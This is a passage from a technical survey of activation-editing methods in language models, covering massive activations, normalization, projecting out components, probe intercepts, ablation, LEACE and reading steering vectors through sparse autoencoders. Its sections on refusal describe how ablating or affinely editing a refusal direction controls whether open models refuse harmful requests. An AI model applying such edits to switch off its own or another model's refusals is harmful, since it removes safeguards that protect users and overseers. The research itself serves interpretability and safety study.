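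Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinates that contributed most to the cosine. In the transformer layers they list, the squared correlation with the original cosines was the same to three decimals whether they removed three coordinates or five. This suggests masking coordinates in order of contribution and stopping when the next one makes no difference. A researcher should apply this rule to ordinary text before looking at the concept examples, because otherwise it is easy to keep masking until two directions look as similar as expected.

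Masking can miss an outlier that doesn't line up with a coordinate, as in the model that Elhage and colleagues trained with a rotated residual stream. It can also remove part of the concept, which is why the Gemma 3 case also needed a steering test. Masking is suitable only for analysis, because some models can hardly predict text without their massive activations.

### Leaving out early tokens

Massive activations occur mostly at the start of a text, so many researchers drop the first tokens before averaging. Tuomi dropped the first 16. Sofroniew and colleagues started at the 50th token, as did Hollowell, and Scherbakov and colleagues dropped the first 50. Dropping these tokens changes the class means and therefore every estimator that uses averaged activations.

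Tuomi chose a cutoff to avoid extreme values, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues chose the 50th token because a story's emotion should be apparent by then. Avoiding extreme values alone doesn't seem to require skipping so many tokens. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured how much the length of an activation varies between texts at each position of a prompt. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token had its own distribution of lengths, and the variation stabilized after the first few tokens. In Gemma, the variation stayed high at many layers.

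A cutoff doesn't remove periods and newlines that have extreme values later in the text. It also needs long texts. Stories of 200 to 400 words lose little, but a short online comment may have no 50th token. Researchers with short texts can instead drop only the first token, or filter by length as Delisle and Tan did.

### Unit-normalizing activations

Dividing each activation by its length, $x / \|x\|$, limits how much any one token can contribute. If a first token is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others, it accounts for 99.9% of the total squared length before normalization and 0.1% after. Normalization changes class means, PC1 and projection scores, but not the cosine between two activations.

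Scaling each activation to unit length works against rare tokens with long activations, but not against a coordinate that is large at every token. In the 101-coordinate example, the outlier accounts for most of nearly every activation's length, so after normalization it is close to +1 or −1 and is still the first principal component. Normalization also adds noise to the concept, because it shrinks the concept coordinates by a factor that depends on the outlier's value at that token. It doesn't remove the shared offset either.

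Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether normalization discards information about concepts. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, two on sentiment and one each on truthfulness and toxicity. For each, they trained separate linear probes on raw activations, normalized activations and activation length alone. The normalized probes were about as accurate as the raw ones at every layer, and the length probes stayed near chance. So researchers can normalize activations before probing for these concepts with little loss of accuracy.

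The result is partly expected for Llama and Qwen because their activation lengths vary relatively little at the middle and later layers. Normalizing there is close to multiplying by a constant, which a probe can easily adjust for. Gemma is a stronger test because its lengths vary much more. The result could still differ for a concept that the model expresses through length, perhaps some kind of intensity.

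An activation's length does matter when researchers edit it while the model runs. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations until they had a cosine of 0.7 with the concept direction, then compared different lengths. Keeping the original length made the model's predictions on ordinary text much worse. Making the rotated activations 20% longer lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the intended effect on the output by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has less room for everything else the model needs to represent.

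### Projecting out leading components

Projection deletes whole directions, so it can remove an outlier that is spread over several coordinates. Mu and Viswanath's method for word vectors subtracts the mean and then the leading principal components $u_1, \dots, u_K$:

$$x' = (x - \mu) - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big(u_i \cdot (x - \mu)\big)\, u_i$$

They suggested removing about one component per 100 coordinates. In the 101-coordinate example that means one component, which is the right number because PC1 is the outlier and removing a second component would delete the concept.

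On real data, the best choice of $K$ is less clear. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the results depended heavily on $K$. In RoBERTa's final layer, similarity scores matched human ratings better after removing one component than after removing seven, the number the rule gives for 768 coordinates. In GPT-2's final layer, no choice of $K$ helped significantly. Parupudi found that removing ten components improved similarity scores only in models with concentrated variance.

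Variance also doesn't show which directions the model depends on. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used only the weights of six models to find a two-dimensional subspace that attention heads share. Deleting it removed 82% to 96% of the models' ability to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This subspace differed from those spanned by the leading components and by the outlier dimensions.

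Sofroniew and colleagues changed the method in two ways when they computed their emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found the components on emotionally neutral transcripts, keeping enough of them to explain 50% of the variance there. This makes it less likely that the emotion itself is a leading component. They then removed these components from the 171 vectors and left the activations alone:

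$$d' = d - \sum_{i=1}^{K} (u_i \cdot d)\, u_i$$

The projection score $d' \cdot x$ equals the dot product of $d$ with the activation after the same components are removed, so removing them from the direction or from the activations gives the same scores. The choice matters a lot for steering, because only removing the components from the activations could do the kind of damage that Delisle and Tan measured.

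Sofroniew and colleagues say they took this step because things unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced the scores. They report that it reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation, but that their qualitative findings also held with the raw vectors. They give no numbers for the comparison.

### When projection deletes part of the concept

Some neutral passages are a little warmer or more formal than others, so a component computed from neutral text can overlap with an emotion direction. If the two have a cosine of 0.6, projecting out the component removes 36% of the emotion direction's squared length. What remains has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction, and more data doesn't fix this error.

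Projecting out a component $u$ helps when the estimation error along $u$ is larger than the true difference along $u$. Let $f$ be the true difference and $e$ the error in the estimate, so that $d = f + e$. Keeping the component leaves an error of $|e \cdot u|$, and deleting it leaves an error of $|f \cdot u|$. In the 101-coordinate example, suppose the concept shifts the outlier coordinate by 10. With 100 examples per class, the sampling error there is 14.1, so deleting the coordinate improves the vector. With 1,000 per class, the error falls to 4.5, and deletion makes the vector worse.

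This may be why the step mattered so little for Sofroniew and colleagues. They averaged 1,200 stories per emotion and used the same 100 topics for every emotion, which leaves little sampling error and cancels much of the effect of topic. Hollowell followed the same design with Gemma 2 27B and 500 neutral dialogues, and the projection removed 18% of the raw vectors' variance. The table shows how strongly PC1 and PC2 of the emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of pleasantness (valence) and intensity (arousal) for 45 emotions. The first two rows come from layer 31 of 46, and the last two from the model's input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before any layer runs.

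| Depth and rating | Raw vectors | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, valence | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| Layer 31, arousal | 0.619 | 0.668 |
| Embeddings, valence | 0.378 | 0.479 |
| Embeddings, arousal | 0.282 | 0.179 |

At layer 31, the gains are small compared with the uncertainty from having only 45 emotions. Hollowell's 95% interval for the valence correlation after projection runs from 0.54 to 0.85. At the embeddings, the projection lowered an already weak arousal correlation by 0.1. The neutral components may have contained some arousal, but the drop could also be chance.

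Cleaned vectors can still score highest on tokens that carry little meaning. Hollowell scored the 171 cleaned vectors on 47,274 documents, and 90 had their highest score on a bare numeral, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word. About half of the vectors' top 20 passages also peaked on such a token, compared with 66% for random directions. There is no matching count for the raw vectors, so it is unclear whether the projection reduced the problem.

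The effect was much larger in two small Qwen2.5 models. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for eight emotions from 7,417 short labeled texts and removed the neutral components that explain 50% of the variance. One component was enough, because it explained 99.74% of the neutral variance in the 0.5B model and 99.12% in the 3B model. The table compares the vectors before and after this removal. AUROC is the probability that a text with the emotion scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The last four rows use tweets.

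| Measure | 0.5B, raw | 0.5B, projected | 3B, raw | 3B, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for recognizing emotions, averaged over layers | 0.616 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Cosine of positive-minus-negative emotion with the sentiment direction | 0.076 | 0.717 | 0.166 | 0.664 |
| Effect of steering on the sentiment score | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.276 | 1.214 |
| Share of the sentiment direction within the span of the emotion vectors | 59.4% | 66.9% | 57.4% | 62.9% |
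| Accuracy of a sentiment probe trained on the eight emotion scores | 88.7% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% |

The positive-minus-negative vector steered the models less than the strongest of 50 random directions before the projection, and more than it afterward. But the projection made the sentiment probe slightly less accurate. The last two rows may explain the difference. The raw vectors already spanned most of the same part of the sentiment direction as the projected vectors, but each one also contained a large amount of the neutral component. A probe with eight scores can combine them so that this component cancels, whereas a single vector used for steering or for a cosine still contains it.

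The component is probably the massive activation at the first token, though Khan and colleagues don't identify it. They computed the emotion vectors from bare text by averaging over all tokens, including the first, where Qwen's extreme values fall. One direction then mainly tracks text length. A component with 99.74% of the variance has a standard deviation about 20 times that of everything else combined. Even with some 930 texts per emotion, the sampling error along it would be more than half as large as the typical variation in all other directions together. If this explanation is right, leaving out the first token might have worked as well as the projection.

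The raw vectors can also make deletion tests misleading. Khan and colleagues deleted the span of the eight vectors from the 3B model's activations and measured accuracy on 600 movie-review sentences. Accuracy fell by 4.17 percentage points when they deleted the raw span and by 0.33 when they deleted the projected span. A researcher who saw only the first number could have attributed to emotion an effect that came mostly from the neutral component.

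Other researchers have adopted the 50% rule without testing it against raw vectors. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) used 250 neutral stories and reports that the right emotion ranked 3.9 out of 23 on average after the projection, against 12 by chance. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applied the rule to Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B with nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral ones. With nine stories, the sampling error of a class mean is a third of a standard deviation in every direction, compared with about 3% of one for 1,200 stories, so the projection has more error to remove. But 40 neutral stories give only a rough estimate of the components. The method as described also applies the projection to each emotion's average activation without first subtracting a shared mean, so the shared offset stays in the vectors unless the neutral components happen to include its direction.

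## Bias terms in probes, ablation and steering

Centering, masking and projection change the activations or the concept direction. Researchers can instead leave both unchanged and add a constant, called a bias term or intercept, to the formula for a probe or for an edit to a running model. Omitting this constant amounts to assuming that it should be zero.

### Linear and affine functions

A linear function of an activation is a weighted sum of its coordinates, $w \cdot x$. An affine function adds a constant:

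$$s(x) = w \cdot x + c$$

A linear function is 0 at the zero vector, so measuring a concept with one assumes that a zero activation contains none of that concept. In the toy example, the concept coordinate averages 2 for negative examples and 4 for positive ones. Dividing it by the gap of 2 gives average scores of 1 and 2, as if the negative examples had half as much of the concept as the positive ones. Adding a bias term of −1 changes these averages to 0 and 1.

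Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that work on linear representations has left this choice ambiguous. Zero is a poor default, in their view, because typical activations are far from the origin and the typical level of most behaviors is not "none". They measure a concept relative to a reference activation $x_0$ instead:

$$a(x) = \frac{d \cdot (x - x_0)}{\|d\|^2}$$

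Only the part of $x_0$ along $d$ affects the result, so the correction is a single number for each concept.

### Probes without an intercept

The least-squares probe shows what a missing intercept does. Label the positive examples $+1$ and the negative ones $-1$, and choose the $w$ that minimizes the average of $(w \cdot x - y)^2$. The best $w$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[x x^\top]\, w = \mathbb{E}[y\, x]$. With equally many positive and negative examples, the right side is half the difference of means $d$. The matrix on the left is $S + m m^\top$, where $m$ is the mean of all the examples and $S$ is their total covariance. Therefore

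$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(S + m m^\top)^{-1} d$$

With an intercept, the weights are $w_c = \tfrac{1}{2} S^{-1} d$ and the constant is $-w_c \cdot m$. Without one, the term $m m^\top$ acts like extra variance along the mean, so the probe gives that direction less weight. The projection of the mean on the weights shrinks accordingly:

$$m \cdot w = \frac{m \cdot w_c}{1 + m^\top S^{-1} m}$$

When the mean is long compared with the spread along it, the weights are nearly perpendicular to the mean.

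In the first two coordinates of the toy example, let the concept coordinate be exactly 4 or 2. Then $m = (3, 10)$, $d = (2, 0)$ and

$$S + m m^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 30 \\ 30 & 100 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = (1, -0.3)$$

These weights are perpendicular to the mean and 17 degrees away from the concept direction. They still classify perfectly, since $4 - 3 = 1$ and $2 - 3 = -1$. The constant coordinate adds the −3 that an intercept would otherwise add. With an intercept of −3, the smallest weights that fit are $(1, 0)$, the true direction.

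The tilt can't be detected from accuracy on similar data, but it shifts the probe's scores when the offset changes. If the second coordinate falls from 10 to 8 in a different kind of text, every score rises by 0.6, which is 30% of the gap between the classes. Steering with $w$ also lowers the second coordinate by 0.3 for each unit of the concept it adds.

A larger offset can make the tilt smaller. If the constant coordinate were 100, the weights would be $(1, -0.03)$, less than 2 degrees off, and if it were 1, they would be $(1, -3)$, 72 degrees off. Without a constant coordinate, the only weight would be 0.1. The direction would be right, but the scores would be 0.4 and 0.2, so the probe would classify every example as positive.

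Unequal class sizes cause a further error. If a fraction $p$ of the examples are positive, the right side becomes $2p(1-p)\,d + (2p-1)\,m$, which includes a multiple of the mean $m$.

Adding an intercept doesn't help much if training penalizes it. Probes are usually trained with a penalty on the sum of squared weights, and some software, such as scikit-learn's liblinear solver, treats the intercept as the weight of an extra coordinate that is always 1. Scikit-learn's default solver for logistic regression leaves the intercept unpenalized. In the toy example, the −3 can come from the intercept or from the coordinate that is always 10. With a small penalty, the combination that minimizes it is an intercept of −0.03 and a weight of −0.297, so the tilt is still about 17 degrees. Leaving the intercept out of the penalty or centering the activations first fixes this. Marks and Tegmark centered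 the activations and fitted their probes without a bias term. For least squares with classes of equal size, this gives the same weights as an unpenalized intercept.

### Replacing a component with zero, the mean or a learned constant

Ablation means disabling part of a running model to see what that part does or to suppress a behavior. Directional ablation does this by projecting out a concept direction. In the toy example, it sets the first coordinate to 0 for every input, which is below both classes. The negative class averages 2 and the positive class averages 4, so 0 is as far from the negative average as the positive average is.

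Directional ablation along a unit vector $u$ shifts the mean activation $m$ by $-(m \cdot u)\,u$, removing its component along $u$. If $u$ is perpendicular to $m$, the mean doesn't change. Otherwise, ablation removes part of the mean, which MLPs in models such as Phi-2 use as a firing threshold.

Researchers who ablate whole components, such as an attention head, face the same problem. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of texts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that the zero point is arbitrary. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the texts. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), the reduced model needed more components to perform well with zero ablation.

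Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's activation can damage a model's predictions. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false or contradictory information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or as something unlike any training input. A component's importance should be measured by deletion alone, so they search for the constant that damages predictions least, starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent. Any constant deletes all the component's information about the input, so the additional damage from a worse constant must come from spoofing.

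They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences that the model must complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So most of a typical component's apparent importance came from the replacement value, even with mean ablation. This is one task in a small model, but the gap is large enough that comparing importance scores from different ablation methods is risky. *MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark, also uses the learned constant and starts the search at the mean.

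### Affine concept editing

Marshall and colleagues apply the same idea to a single direction. Their method, affine concept editing, first removes the part of the activation along a direction $r$, then adds back a constant amount plus an adjustable one:

$$x' = x - \operatorname{proj}_r(x) + a_0\, r + \alpha\, r$$

Here $\operatorname{proj}_r(x)$ is the part of $x$ along $r$. The difference of means gives the direction of $r$, and two conditions determine its length and the constant $a_0$. The average edited activation should equal $\mu^-$, the mean of examples without the behavior, at $\alpha = 0$, and $\mu^+$, the mean of examples with it, at $\alpha = 1$.

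Removing the projection leaves nothing along $r$, so only the added terms contribute there. The first condition gives $a_0 r = \operatorname{proj}_r(\mu^-)$, and the second gives $a_0 r + r = \operatorname{proj}_r(\mu^+)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$r = \operatorname{proj}_r(\mu^+ - \mu^-) = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

So $r$ must be the difference of means $d$ at its original length, and the edit is

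$$x' = x - \operatorname{proj}_d(x) + \operatorname{proj}_d(\mu^-) + \alpha\, d$$

For inputs like the examples, the two class means differ only along $d$, so the average activation already matches in every other direction. For other inputs, the edit corrects only the component along $d$, so differences in other directions may remain.

The table shows the toy example's first coordinate after each edit.

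| Edit | Positive example, originally 4 | Negative example, originally 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add $d$ | 6 | 4 |
| Subtract $d$ | 2 | 0 |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Directional ablation, then add $d$ | 2 | 2 |
| Affine edit, $\alpha = 0$ | 2 | 2 |
| Affine edit, $\alpha = 1$ | 4 | 4 |

Adding a steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, so the result depends on how much of the concept was already there. Ablation removes that dependence but sets every activation to the same arbitrary level of the concept. In the toy example, ablating the concept and then adding $d$ back is meant to restore the concept, but the activations only reach the average of the negative examples.

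### Tests on refusal

Marshall and colleagues tested the edit on refusal in ten open models, including Llama 3 70B. They estimated $d$ from activations at the last prompt token of harmful and harmless requests. They applied the edit to all tokens at one layer near the middle, which they chose by looking at the results. Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal.

They call a method standardized if the strength $\alpha$ alone determines the behavior, regardless of the request. Adding a steering vector to Llama 3 8B was not standardized, because at some strengths the model still complied with harmless requests and refused harmful ones. With the affine edit, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests were much closer at each strength. They report an improvement in the other models too, although in some no method fully controlled refusal.

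Even in Llama 3 8B, the match was imperfect at 0 and 1, where the derivation puts the class averages. The edit was nearly standardized at −0.5 and 1.5. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be slightly wrong or that removing a single direction may not erase all the information. The derivation also fixes only the average activation, and a model's average response can differ from its response to the average activation.

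Directional ablation made Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, output strings of unrelated characters, while the affine edit with $\alpha = 0$ gave coherent text. Marshall and colleagues found from the activations that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. One would expect this if the average activation has a large component along $d$, because ablation deletes that component and the affine edit restores it. Marshall and colleagues give only one example of the contrast, which shows that the failure can occur but not how often it does.

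Later comparisons of directional ablation and affine concept editing often change more than the bias term. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino, et al., 2025), which compares ways of choosing a refusal direction, describes directional ablation as usually applied before and within every layer, and affine concept editing as usually applied at a single layer. A difference in results could therefore come from the bias term or from the number of edits.

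### Moving the origin or tilting the direction

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, compared the bias term with plain ablation at one and the same place, the residual stream after the last layer. Only a normalization and a linear map follow, so they could calculate the effect of ablation on the next token exactly. For a unit direction $u$ and strength $s$, the model's scores for the vocabulary change, up to a positive factor, from $\ell(x)$ to

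$$\ell(x) - s\sqrt{D}\;\frac{x \cdot u}{\|x\|}\; t$$

Here $D$ is the number of coordinates and $t$ is a fixed list with one number per vocabulary token. Ablation always raises and lowers the same tokens, and the cosine between $x$ and $u$ determines by how much. The edit has little effect on ordinary text only if this cosine is close to zero there, but the shared offset keeps it away from zero when $u$ overlaps with the offset. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cosine averaged −0.28 on ordinary requests.

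In Gemma-2-9B, the added term was 1.03 times as large as the spread of the model's own scores, so the same few tokens kept scoring highest and half of the outputs collapsed into repetition. In every other combination of model and direction, the ratio was at most 0.90, and on average 0.6% of outputs collapsed. The evidence for the threshold therefore comes from a single model.

There are two ways to bring the cosine on ordinary text to zero on average. One is the constant from affine concept editing. The other, which Dang and Ngo call centered ablation, removes the mean direction of ordinary activations, $\hat\mu$, from $u$, rescales the result to length 1 and ablates along that:

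$$u_c \propto u - (u \cdot \hat\mu)\,\hat\mu$$

This is nearly the same tilt that a probe without an intercept finds. In the toy example, with ordinary text as the negative examples, $u_c$ is $(0.98, -0.20, 0)$.

The two corrections differ when activations vary in length. For example, an ordinary activation of $(3, 15, 0)$ points in the same direction as the negative mean $(2, 10, 0)$ but is 1.5 times as long. The affine edit changes its first coordinate to 2, while centered ablation leaves it unchanged. But tilting the direction loses part of the class difference, so the affine edit moves the target examples farther, by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1 - \omega^2}$, where $\omega$ is the absolute cosine between $u$ and $\hat\mu$.

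Dang and Ngo tested centered ablation and the affine edit on eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They counted an answer to an ordinary request as rewritten if its string similarity to the unedited answer was below 50%. In Gemma-2-9B, centered ablation cut the share of collapsed outputs from 50% to 1%. In the four models with $\omega$ above 0.3, it rewrote 12 to 40 percentage points fewer ordinary answers than plain ablation did. In three of those models, the affine edit rewrote 39 to 46 points more than centered ablation, so it preserved ordinary answers no better than plain ablation. But the affine edit was often more effective than centered ablation at changing refusal, and in models with a small $\omega$ the choice of method usually mattered little.

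This doesn't contradict the RWKV result, because the last layer is an unusual place to edit. The normalization there discards an activation's length, which favors a correction that also ignores length. Dang and Ngo make no claim about the middle layers, where the edit changes the outputs of later attention and MLP layers and no exact formula exists.

They also found that multiple-choice tests miss most of the damage. No edit changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by more than 0.7 points, yet plain ablation rewrote up to 88% of ordinary open-ended answers. Even with the correct origin, ablation doesn't remove every concept. Ablating emotion directions at the normal strength changed the judged emotion of the text by only 2.9 points out of 100 on average, probably because tone is spread over many tokens, whereas a refusal often depends on the first few.

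### The smallest edit that erases a concept

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derive the bias term from a different requirement. They look for the affine function that prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept that is either present or absent, the solution simplifies to

$$g(x) = x - \frac{d^\top S^{-1}(x - m)}{d^\top S^{-1} d}\; d$$

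The fraction measures the concept using $S^{-1} d$, the weights of a least-squares probe with an intercept. The edit then subtracts that multiple of $d$. This leaves the mean $m$ unchanged and gives every toy example a first coordinate of 3, halfway between the classes.

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that this formula reduces to directional ablation if the activations have a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction. A shared offset violates the first condition and outlier dimensions violate the second.

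Gaintseva and colleagues also study switching, which replaces a concept with its opposite or with another concept. The plain version subtracts the projection twice, which in the toy example turns 4 into −4 and 2 into −2. Reflecting around the mean instead turns 4 into 2 and 2 into 4, so the classes swap places. Their method, MidSteer, maps one concept onto another without mapping the second back onto the first.

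They used all three methods to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat by editing the outputs of the attention layers. A classifier scored toxicity, and a language model rated how well four unrelated concepts were preserved, on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows the results at the highest strength.

| Method | Toxicity | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.371 | 8.46 |
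| Plain switch | 0.380 | 3.11 |
| Switch with mean and covariance | 0.346 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 8.48 |

Correcting for the mean and the covariance prevented almost all of the damage to unrelated concepts, though it lowered toxicity only a little. Both corrections were added at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the bias term contributes. In preliminary experiments, Marshall and colleagues replaced their simpler projection with LEACE, which didn't improve their control over refusal and often made it worse. The simpler projection already had a bias term, so the bias term may matter more than the covariance. But the tasks and the edited components also differ between the studies, and estimating a covariance matrix takes far more data than estimating a mean. Gaintseva and colleagues estimated their covariance matrix from 50,000 samples.

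If the label of every example is known, an even smaller edit is possible. A blog post by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, shows that with classes of equal size, one should subtract $d/2$ from each positive example and add $d/2$ to each negative one. This moves both class means to their midpoint and leaves the variation within each class unchanged. The group warns that the edit can backfire because the shift depends on the label. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often detected the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The group expects fewer problems with a finished model, which can't adapt to the traces of the label that the edit leaves.

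### Why adding a vector can be optimal

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Surgery* that a model whose information about toxicity has been erased might not recognize toxic text, and could even produce more of it. They look instead for the smallest affine edit that moves the toxic examples so that their mean matches the mean of the non-toxic ones.

The best edit adds the same vector, $\mu^- - \mu^+$, to every toxic example. To see why, let $\delta(x)$ be the displacement of an example. Its average squared length splits into two parts:

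$$\mathbb{E}\|\delta(x)\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}\,\delta(x)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\delta(x) - \mathbb{E}\,\delta(x)\|^2$$

The first part is fixed because the average displacement must equal the gap between the means. The second part reaches its minimum of zero when every example moves by the same amount. Adding the full difference of means is therefore the least disruptive way to match the two averages. This justifies a common practice, but only for edits to the class that has to move. In the toy example, subtracting 2 from the positive examples moves them to 2, but subtracting 2 from all examples also moves the negative ones to 0.

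The theorem is about distances between activations, not the quality of the text. It is consistent with the experiments in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, where the mean of the differences beat PCA and classifier directions on most tasks.

Singh and colleagues also derive an edit that matches the covariances of the two classes as well as their means. It multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$ and adds the bias $\mu^- - W\mu^+$. They tested both edits on GPT-2 large by changing the last hidden state at each step, but only when it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. They sampled 25 continuations for each prompt.

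| Edit | Toxicity of the worst continuation, average | Share rated toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 25% | 24.7 |
| Match the means | 0.33 | 16% | 28.0 |
| Match means and covariances | 0.29 | 9% | 30.7 |

Matching the covariances reduced toxicity further but made the text less fluent, as measured with a larger model. Several methods that need extra training or gradients during generation did better, with worst-case toxicity as low as 0.21.

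### Where one constant is not enough

A steering vector added at every token is a bias term, because it is the same for all inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds that steering works better when the differences within individual training pairs point in similar directions. When they don't, their average represents few of them well. *Curveball Steering* (2026) sorted the negative examples of one behavior into clusters and computed a steering vector for each. These vectors pointed in substantially different directions from the overall one, so a single vector is a compromise between the directions that suit different regions of activation space.

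An affine edit with a full matrix can vary with the input. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes two lines of recent work, one that learns affine maps from one class's distribution to the other's and one that allows several clusters per class. *WAQS* (2026) gets an affine edit from a probe with a quadratic term. The gradient of a linear probe's score is always $w$, so a step along it adds the same vector everywhere. For the score $x^\top Q x + w \cdot x + c$, with a symmetric matrix $Q$, a step of size $\eta$ gives

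$$x' = x + \eta\,(2Qx + w) = (I + 2\eta Q)\,x + \eta w$$

This edit multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, so it can be built directly into the model's weights with no extra computation. The bias $c$ drops out of the gradient, so it doesn't affect the edit, but it still sets the probe's boundary between the classes.

### Steering vectors read through sparse autoencoders

A difference of means has no shared offset, which is usually an advantage. It becomes a problem when researchers want to know what a steering vector contains and pass it through a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's first step, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

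$$h(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative and, in some versions, small positive values to zero. The encoder is trained on activations that include their usual offset, and the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ compensates for it. Suppose a feature in the toy example has encoder weights $(0, -1, 0)$ and a bias of 10. On every real activation, its value is $-10 + 10 = 0$. On the steering vector $(2, 0, 0)$, which is orthogonal to the feature's encoder weights, its value is 10, the same as on the zero vector.

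In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) computed a steering vector for corrigibility at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. They encoded it with a published autoencoder, then encoded a vector of zeros the same way. Four of the five most active features were the same in both cases.

| Feature | Value for the steering vector | Value for the zero vector |
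|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The steering vector contributed only about 6 of the 95 units of its top feature's activation, and the bias supplied the rest. One reason is that the steering vector was much shorter than a typical model activation, so its dot products with the encoder weights were small. Making it longer doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary model activations have a strongly negative component along feature 4888, which the bias cancels. The subtraction that produces the steering vector removes that component, and rescaling can't restore it.

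A second problem would remain even with the right offset. Autoencoder features can't have negative activations, but a steering vector can work partly by reducing a feature. Of the features active on either the positive or the negative prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones. The encoder outputs zero for these decreases and can also show false increases in other features. For example, feature 14004 was active on the negative prompts and points almost opposite to feature 3517 (cosine −0.82). When the steering vector reduced feature 14004, the encoder showed feature 3517 as active, even though feature 3517 was rarely active on either set of prompts.

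Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting. Every input then has its normal offset, and the differences can be negative. In the toy example, the feature is 0 on both classes, so the difference is correctly 0. They hadn't tested this, and they note that each difference then includes the errors of two encodings.

OpenAI researchers followed the same order of steps in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They ranked autoencoder features by the difference in their activations, steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the 40 that produced the behavior most strongly. The steering step is a useful safeguard because a large difference shows only that a feature accompanies a behavior. *EasyEdit2* (2025), a steering toolkit, includes a method that refines a difference of means with a sparse autoencoder. Anyone using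 such a method should first check what the autoencoder returns for a vector of zeros.
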